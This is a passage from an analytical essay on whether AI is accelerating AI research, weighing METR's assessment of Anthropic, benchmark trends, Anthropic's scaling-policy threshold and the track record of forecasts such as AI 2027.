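The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in effort, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, which is below the survey's 9% but still above the 5%. The threshold would be higher if research effort has grown faster than they assume, perhaps because of the rapid growth in coding agents.

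The gain per point could also have increased recently, which an average since early 2025 wouldn't show. Suppose the first 8 of the 16 points raised uplift from 1 to 1.5 and the next 8 raised it from 1.5 to 4. The gain per point would have gone from 5% to 12%, and a few more points might take it past the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has been increasing. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

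Even if AI passed the threshold, the acceleration might not last. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. Progress is fast until those branches are bare. For example, if a program uses half of a chip's capacity, even a perfect agent can only double the program's speed.

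Amdahl's law applies to algorithms too. Suppose training a model has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times more efficient would reduce the total computing power needed by a factor of 1.8, and no further improvement to it could bring the reduction to a factor of 2. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can help with the other part. They expect AI to help most where testing a change takes little computing power, as when making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model, where testing can require large training runs.

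## Has AI research sped up, and is AI the cause?

Greenblatt's rule predicts how much research should speed up when AI makes researchers more productive. METR tried to measure how much it has sped up at Anthropic. METR's staff studied the company's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published their assessment on November 5. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

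### What METR could see

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and the efficiency of its training methods, and records of headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them.

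METR's full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic redacted parts of it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be true, but much of the hidden evidence was ambiguous, and METR's team disagreed about the conclusions. Readers can mostly judge only the benchmark evidence.

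### The benchmark trend

Anthropic tracks its models' progress with the AECI, its internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR found that the AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's broader estimate of the speedup, about 2 times, also draws on interviews and other internal data. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, both outside that interval.

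The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how task difficulty is distributed. If one model raises the score on a benchmark from 50% to 75% and the next raises it to 90%, the second improvement in ability could be larger or smaller than the first, depending on how much harder the remaining tasks are. Under other assumptions, the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

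#### When did the trend change?

The result also depends on the date chosen for the break in the trend. Anthropic showed this in April 2026, when it released Claude Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, growth rose 1.9-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. Moving the break to Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, made the increase 4.3-fold, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year.

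Both estimates relied heavily on Mythos Preview, which scored about six points above the earlier trend. Placing the break later leaves less time for the same jump, which makes the new line steeper. Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a single model might be a fluke. Anthropic could also have made an unusually large, one-time increase in training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested to him that it was about five times larger.

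Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes new unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three such models in July, August to September, and September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR dated models by when most employees could use them, so that it could put released and unreleased ones on the same timeline.

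The unreleased models are good evidence that the faster progress wasn't a one-time jump. The released models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a return to the old rate. After such a jump, later models should run parallel to the old trend, but the unreleased models rose more steeply, which makes a lasting change more likely. Outsiders can't test these models, so this part of the argument depends on Anthropic's scores and METR's reading of them.

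#### Catching up with rivals

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. A company that starts behind its rivals can improve faster than they do for a while by copying methods that already work. Suppose the best models in the industry gain 15 points a year, and a company that is six points behind catches up within a year. It gains 21 points that year. If it had previously kept pace with the others at 15 points a year, that is 1.4 times its old rate, even though progress at the frontier hasn't sped up.

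Todd raised this possibility too, since Anthropic had been behind on Epoch AI's index. METR also warns that Anthropic's growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary growth afterwards look like acceleration. Anthropic reported 15.5 points a year for the earlier period, which is close to Epoch AI's rate for the whole industry, so the company doesn't look especially slow. But the two indexes use different benchmarks, so METR's estimate with other companies' models is probably the better check.

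Catching up with rivals can explain only a limited gain, because the advantage disappears once Anthropic reaches them. If Anthropic's models keep improving at nearly twice the old rate for another year or two, this explanation will become much harder to defend.

The table collects the estimates.

| Method | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
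| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times (1.3 to 3 plausible) |

Every estimate is above 1, so Anthropic's scores have very probably been rising faster. The evidence that they have been rising twice as fast is much weaker.

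### Is AI responsible for the increase?

METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI. This is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, an 80% share means that AI added about 0.7 and other causes about 0.2, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

METR reached this figure partly because it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic may well have used much more computing power each year, but it was already doing so before October 2025, so the increase contributed to progress in both periods. METR could check this against the company's records, which are much better evidence than the price of Mythos Preview.

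AI could plausibly have helped by making ideas quicker to test. One researcher said in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. But another interviewee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR heard that research was speeding up mainly because AI assisted people, with early signs of AI contributing on its own.

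METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share grew later. If the pace has been steady since October 2025, the other causes must have faded at about the time AI's contribution grew, which would be quite a coincidence. Alternatively, the pace may have kept increasing, in which case the 1.9 figure averages a smaller acceleration at first and a larger one now. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further, which supports the second explanation.

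#### Computing power for experiments

Computing power for experiments matters as well as training compute. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% after accounting for the computing power that Anthropic uses to test ideas. If AI makes researchers more productive, they can use more computing power, and the company has a strong incentive to give it to them.

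Suppose AI makes researchers 1.9 times as productive and Anthropic also gives them 1.9 times as much computing power for experiments as they would have had on the old trend. Under Greenblatt's rule, the extra labour speeds up research by a factor of 1.9^0.55, or 1.42, and the extra computing power by a factor of 1.9^0.45, or 1.33, which together give the full 1.9. Labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, so if the two inputs together explain METR's 80%, AI labour explains only 44%.

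How much this changes METR's conclusion depends on what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then neither increase would have happened without AI, and METR's 80% could still be right. But a forecaster needs to separate the two increases, because a better model can make every researcher more productive as soon as they start using it, whereas each increase in computing power requires more chips. If Tadepalli is right, a shortage of chips would slow Anthropic down more than METR's 80% suggests.

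The argument also holds only if computing power for experiments has grown faster than before, and we can't infer how much it grew from the incentive to increase it. Anthropic could largely settle the question by publishing that growth rate before and after October 2025.

### The outcome is made of benchmarks too

METR measured the pace of AI research with the AECI, which is itself built from benchmarks. By that measure, research went faster after coding scores rose and AI companies used the models in their research. This looks like the evidence that earlier links in the chain lacked, but the indicator forecasters want to test is not independent of the outcome they want to test it against.

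Training on checkable tasks could produce the same result even if research skill grew no faster. If general skill kept adding 10 points a year to the AECI while this training went from adding 5 points a year to adding 18, the AECI would grow almost 1.9 times as fast as before.

METR lists among the reasons its estimate could be too high that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not extend to messier ones, as La Nación's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains. METR also mentions evidence that the estimate could instead be too low, since the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world impact.

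The result has some value as a test, because high scores don't guarantee that later scores will rise faster, and the AECI could have continued along its old line. METR says that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on computing power, so some other input would have to grow a lot. Something at Anthropic changed, and greater use of AI is a reasonable explanation. But the AECI can't show whether the faster progress extends to the parts of research that benchmarks leave out, which matter most in the dispute between the constant-lag and persistent-gap views.

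A more independent outcome would be the computing power a company needs to train a model that predicts text with a given accuracy. That depends on the quality of the company's methods and has little to do with coding tests. METR had historical data on Anthropic's training efficiency, so its overall judgment may be less circular than the published trend, but Anthropic's redactions make this hard for anyone else to check.

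Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their dates for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027 largely because of METR's estimate. That estimate is new information about the pace of progress, but it doesn't independently confirm a forecast that already relies on benchmark trends.

### Twelve times the productivity and twice the pace

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. They had reported about half that for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Employees answered with emoji reactions, probably without much thought, which is one reason METR gives the results little weight.

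If one nevertheless takes the 12 at face value, it is possible to calculate how much labour would have to matter for both figures to be right. In the general form of Greenblatt's rule, with computing power held constant,

research speed-up = uplift^a

where *a* is the labour exponent. For an uplift of 12 to produce a speed-up of 1.9, *a* must be ln 1.9 / ln 12, or about 0.26.

| Labour exponent (*a*) | Speed-up if uplift is 12 | Uplift needed for a speed-up of 1.9 |
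|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (Greenblatt's rule) | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.26 | 1.9 | 12 |

An exponent of 0.26 would mean that labour contributes much less to progress than Greenblatt assumed. If employees doubled their productivity again, research would speed up by only 20%, compared with 46% under his rule. The 0.26 figure is only an illustration, because the polls are too unreliable to estimate an exponent from.

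A large overestimate by the staff is at least as likely. Dividing 12 by 1.5, roughly the developers' error in METR's 2025 trial, gives 8. Under Greenblatt's rule, 8 still implies a speed-up of 3.1, so the staff's error would have to be considerably larger than a factor of 1.5. This is quite possible, especially if they counted work they would otherwise have skipped.

Timing could also explain part of the difference. The AECI trend reflects research over the whole year since October 2025, whereas the uplift of 12 describes a model that employees were using at the end of that year, after having weaker models for most of it. If an uplift of 6 better represents the period, the exponent rises to 0.36, and the full effect of the newest model would not yet have appeared in Anthropic's scores.

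Kwa's estimate from merged code is easier to reconcile with METR's result. If AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, Greenblatt's rule implies an uplift of about 2.7, close to Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 for coding agents. This agreement is encouraging because Kwa used the amount of code, not benchmarks. But his number depends on a guess about the value of the new code, and METR's depends on a guess about AI's share of the acceleration. If Tadepalli is right about computing power, an uplift of less than 2 would be enough to explain METR's result.

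### Do other indexes show the same acceleration?

The best score on Epoch AI's public index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since late 2024, with no sign of acceleration. The best score on OpenAI's internal version has risen only 1.2 times as fast since August 2025. At 1.9 times its earlier rate, Anthropic would be gaining about 29 points a year.

The public index would miss some of the change even if METR were right. It covers only models that outsiders can test, so it leaves out Anthropic's unreleased ones. It also tracks the best score from any company, so a company that is behind can speed up a great deal without changing the index until it overtakes the leader.

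Neither reason can hide a lasting acceleration for long. If Anthropic keeps gaining 29 points a year while the public frontier gains 14, the gap between them will grow by 15 points a year, about as much as the industry has gained in a typical year since 2024. Either Anthropic will release models that make the public trend steeper, or it will have to hold back models that are further and further ahead of everything on the market.

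OpenAI's figure is harder to explain this way, because its index is internal and its researchers also use AI heavily. AI may help Anthropic more. Or OpenAI's smaller gain may be closer to what AI normally adds, while Anthropic's includes some catching up. The two companies may also use different benchmarks, so a point on one index may not equal a point on the other. METR studied only Anthropic, so Anthropic's doubled pace is not an estimate for the industry.

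### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Whether the figure is above or below 2 matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company handles risks from its models, includes a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) of the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

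The company's statements moved towards that threshold during 2026.

| Date | Statement | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April | On releasing Mythos Preview | AI had sped up progress by much less than 2 times |
| August | Public Risk Report | significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the same report | just below 2, possibly above it |
| September | Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 times |
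| Before METR's report | Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| November | Filing for its stock market listing | "may imminently meet" the threshold |

Some of these figures describe the trend in scores and others describe AI's effect on progress, so they don't form a single consistent series. In April, the AECI was already growing 1.9 or 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the break date. Anthropic still put AI's contribution far below a factor of 2, an estimate that depended more on its judgment about causes than on the measured trend.

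In a review published in May, well before the autumn assessment, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions were poorly framed, and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because other evidence indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in important fields.

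A more basic criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. Staff surveys about whether a model can replace a researcher don't measure such a speedup. According to METR, this happened over the following months, with AI mostly assisting people.

The public wording of the August report was not false, but it gave readers no idea how close Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration was to 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it said the company might plausibly exceed 2 overall. METR calculated from the report's own figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section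 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold's wording supports her view, since it requires only that Anthropic expect a doubled pace and that AI be a plausible cause. METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, although it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times and isn't confident about them.

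The choice of baseline could still change the answer. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and METR suspects that Anthropic's own earlier rate was unusually slow. The acceleration is 1.9 times when measured against Anthropic's earlier rate, but 1.4 times with other companies' models included, well short of the threshold. McCandlish said on November 5 that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the policy. The baseline Anthropic chooses may matter as much as any new data it reports.

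## How accurate have the forecasts been so far?

METR's team had not expected AI research at Anthropic to speed up substantially, according to the blogger Zvi, and many other forecasters were surprised too. A forecaster can misjudge how well models will do on tests or how much those results will matter in real work. Someone who underestimates how fast scores will rise but overestimates their practical effect may still get the pace of research about right, so it helps to check the two predictions separately.

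### Forecasts of test results

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best model's 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. She started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend would have taken it to somewhat less than 20 hours, and she added a little in case progress had sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours.

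In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. That was half of Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with ten months left. The horizon would reach 24 hours in August if it doubled every 196 days, or in May if it doubled every 89 days. Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and her new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

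Cotra relied less on the 12-hour figure than on the tasks behind it. METR had 19 software engineering tasks that it thought would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also written imperfect versions of a web browser and a C compiler, which would take one person weeks or months.

Cotra's original forecast may be impossible to score exactly, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours on those tasks unreliable. She also suspects that the time horizon means less for very long tasks. People can divide a year-long project into jobs of a few weeks, though several people can't usefully share debugging one failing test. If AI agents could do 80-hour tasks consistently and divide projects well, their horizon might jump from weeks to years with little further improvement. She thinks this will only partly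 work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

She more than quadrupled the horizon she expected but hardly changed her forecast for AI research. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 she thought 10% was about right again. She thought full automation still required a surprising amount of progress in research judgment and creativity.

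A panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in November and December 2025 also underestimated progress on a coding benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's forecasts of the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

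The forecasters were probably too pessimistic, but it is hard to tell by how much because, as a reader pointed out, the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 forecast almost immediately by solving five of them, and the forecast of 14% equals about two. With so few problems, a 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's underlying success rate runs from about 15% to 58%. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, and GPT-5.2 added only two to that total. The institute also found that experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

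In spring 2026, the panel also forecast near-term progress on METR's time horizons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026). Those forecasts will be as hard to score as Cotra's if they concern horizons that METR can't measure reliably.

Forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey predicted 88% by the end of 2025, and the best score was 81%. Faults in the benchmark probably explain some of the error. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in about 16% of the tasks, and a model that failed all of those could score at most 84%. Although the forecasters didn't know it, both predictions could come true only if models passed some faulty tasks by guessing or from memory.

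#### Cotra's other predictions

In January Cotra also named ten milestones in games, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. She gave five about an 80% chance of happening in 2026 and the other five about 20%. In August she judged in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Several systems had got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Claude Fable 5 had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. But nobody had shown an AI system organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and organising a wedding was clearly out of reach.

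The count alone doesn't show that progress was faster than predicted. Her probabilities add up to five milestones by the end of December. If they arrived evenly through the year, about three would have happened by mid-August, and she counted three or four. She relied on her sense of how far ahead each area was, and two AI models helped her find and judge the evidence. She also warns that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them disproportionately easy for AI.

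### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* attached dates to benchmark scores, company revenue, computing power and the effect of AI on research, so its record covers practical effects as well as test results. The AI Futures Project graded its own 2025 predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), expressing each result as a pace relative to the scenario. For example, if revenue took twelve months to reach a level that the scenario had it reaching in six, the pace would be 50%.

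They concluded that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power. To keep those from dominating, they averaged over categories of prediction instead, even though this made the scenario look less accurate.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
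| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | a central path from the April 2025 model | 104% of the pace |
| 80% time horizon | the path on the published graph | 66% of the pace |

The two grades for the time horizon differ because the published graph contained an error. The corrected path is a fairer test of the model, but readers in April 2025 saw the uncorrected one.

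The central path also becomes much steeper later, so matching it so far is less impressive than it looks. On that path, the 80% horizon reaches about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, had an 80% horizon of about four hours. Reaching 120 hours by December would take nearly five doublings, at less than two months each. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon would reach only about 18 hours by then.

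#### Why uplift scored so badly

AI's effect on software research was graded at just 17% of the predicted pace. In a reply to Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters said this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. In another comment, AI Futures Project says that METR's 2025 trial, which appeared after *AI 2027*, showed that the starting estimate was too high. By late 2025, the forecasters thought AI was helping about as much as they had originally believed it was early that year.

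For example, suppose a forecaster expects uplift to rise from 1.2 to 1.4 in a year, and it actually rises from 1.0 to 1.2. The increase is as large as predicted, but measured from the forecaster's starting point of 1.2, there has been no progress.

The low grade therefore makes uplift seem to have grown more slowly than it did, but it also reflects a real error in inferring uplift from benchmark scores. In April 2025 the forecasters already knew the current models' scores on coding tests and still overestimated how much those models were helping, so better forecasts of future scores would not have prevented the error.

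#### The second grading

In August 2026, AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. Kokotajlo used 75% in his own forecast. Some of the rise came from changes in method. The group dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the large miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It also started to estimate the uplift from public and internal models separately. We can't tell from the two overall estimates how much progress had sped up.

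Kokotajlo calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. This calculation assumes that the pace measured so far also applies to the later, much faster part of the scenario. If AI speeds up research less than it does in the scenario, most of the delay is still to come. Kokotajlo gave the method little weight and moved his forecast only one month earlier because of it.

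A pace below 100% is consistent with the authors' probabilities. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing. By publication, they expected slower progress, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presented it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. If they thought there was an 80% chance that progress would be slower than in the scenario, they should have expected a result like 65% or 75% of its pace.

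### Predicted and measured speed-ups

*AI 2027* predicted that AI would make algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast by about April 2026 and 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers all AI progress, including gains from larger training runs, so comparing it with these forecasts requires a conversion.

In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt gives a way to convert a speedup in algorithmic progress into a speedup in overall AI progress. He guesses that better algorithms account for about 60% to 80% of AI progress. If the share is 80% and algorithms improve 1.9 times as fast, overall progress speeds up by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. If the share is 60%, the factor is about 1.5.

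In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated that AI made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.6 times as productive. He estimated that overall AI progress was 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, a smaller gain because engineering is only one input. According to Zvi, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the whole year.

The table shows these estimates on both scales. METR thinks AI probably caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, and the table uses an assumed share of 80%.

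| Source | Algorithms improve | All AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, around April 2026 | 1.5 times as fast | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | 1.2 to 1.3 | 1.15 to 1.2 |
| *AI 2027*, end of 2026 | 1.9 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| METR on Anthropic, October 2026 | 1.9 to 2.2 | 1.7 |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 to 1.5 | 1.3 |

If Greenblatt's April assessment was right, progress was then well behind the *AI 2027* scenario. If METR's main estimate is right, Anthropic had caught up by October and was about two months ahead of the scenario. Zvi puts the lead at several months. But if METR's more cautious estimate is right, Anthropic had only just reached the level that *AI 2027* predicted for the spring, and Greenblatt's forecast for the year was roughly correct.

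If METR's main estimate is right, Greenblatt underestimated how much current models could help with research, while *AI 2027* overestimated how much the models of early 2025 could. People who follow the benchmarks closely can evidently misjudge the models' practical effect in either direction. A simple rule such as halving every forecast of uplift would have improved *AI 2027*'s 2025 forecast but made Greenblatt's 2026 forecast worse.

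Greenblatt had also expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. In a post for Redwood Research, he said this was a mistake, put the ratio at about 20 and thought it might well exceed 100. He thought horizons on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that this gap wasn't growing quickly. Naam's later comparison suggests a much larger gap, but it measures horizons at 80% success instead of 50%.

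### Would better test results change anyone's mind?

If forecasters treat a benchmark as a leading indicator, a surprising result should change what they expect from AI research. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight people who research or forecast AI and ten superforecasters how they would respond to several hypothetical results.

The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed, meaning that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The table gives the median answers.

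| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

If AI succeeded at month-long projects, the superforecasters' probability would more than double, and most of their disagreement with the experts would disappear. The experts' median would hardly change, which is odd if success on such projects is a strong sign of faster progress. The experts may already have expected AI to succeed, or the median of eight answers may be too crude to show a change.

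Neither group thought that AI beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would be very informative, because many participants already expected this by 2027. One participant added that companies would end up training for the test, even if unintentionally, which can raise scores without producing broad skill. The experts would be much more impressed if a panel of their peers agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, they thought a tripling was more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained far more sceptical.

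The groups disagreed most about the consequences for society. METR asked about four extreme outcomes, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every outcome, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed that progress tripled in speed. Experts generally took such a speed-up to mean that human-level AI had arrived and would transform energy use, whereas superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such a transformation.

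METR's finding about Anthropic doesn't settle the main question, because a doubled pace at one company is less than a tripling, and a qualifying two-year period could start as late as January 2027.

### Few outcomes and moving definitions

These forecasts have produced few independent results so far, because one strong model can decide several at once. Claude Mythos Preview lengthened the measured time horizon, raised Anthropic's scores on its capabilities index and coincided with much higher uplift in the company's staff survey, so anyone who failed to foresee that model would have forecast all three too low. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on 38 questions and still found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall, so a handful of related results about AI research can't reliably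 identify the better forecaster.

The events that forecasters predict have also changed. AI Futures Project replaced the superhuman coder with the automated coder, an easier milestone, which makes its 2025 and 2026 dates hard to compare. In August it acknowledged that it had not been clear whether its forecasts allowed for government intervention and other slowdowns. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. All the forecasts now assume no such slowdown. If a government imposed a two-year delay, they would be hard to score, because someone would first have to estimate when the automated coder would otherwise have arrived.

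Cotra graded her own predictions, and AI Futures Project graded its own in *AI 2027*. This matters little for revenue or benchmark scores, since others can look up the same numbers, and AI Futures Project published a spreadsheet of its grades. It matters more for uplift, because the project compared its prediction with its own estimate of what had happened. Next time, the project can use an outside figure from METR's assessment of Anthropic, although AI's share of the speed-up is still METR's guess.
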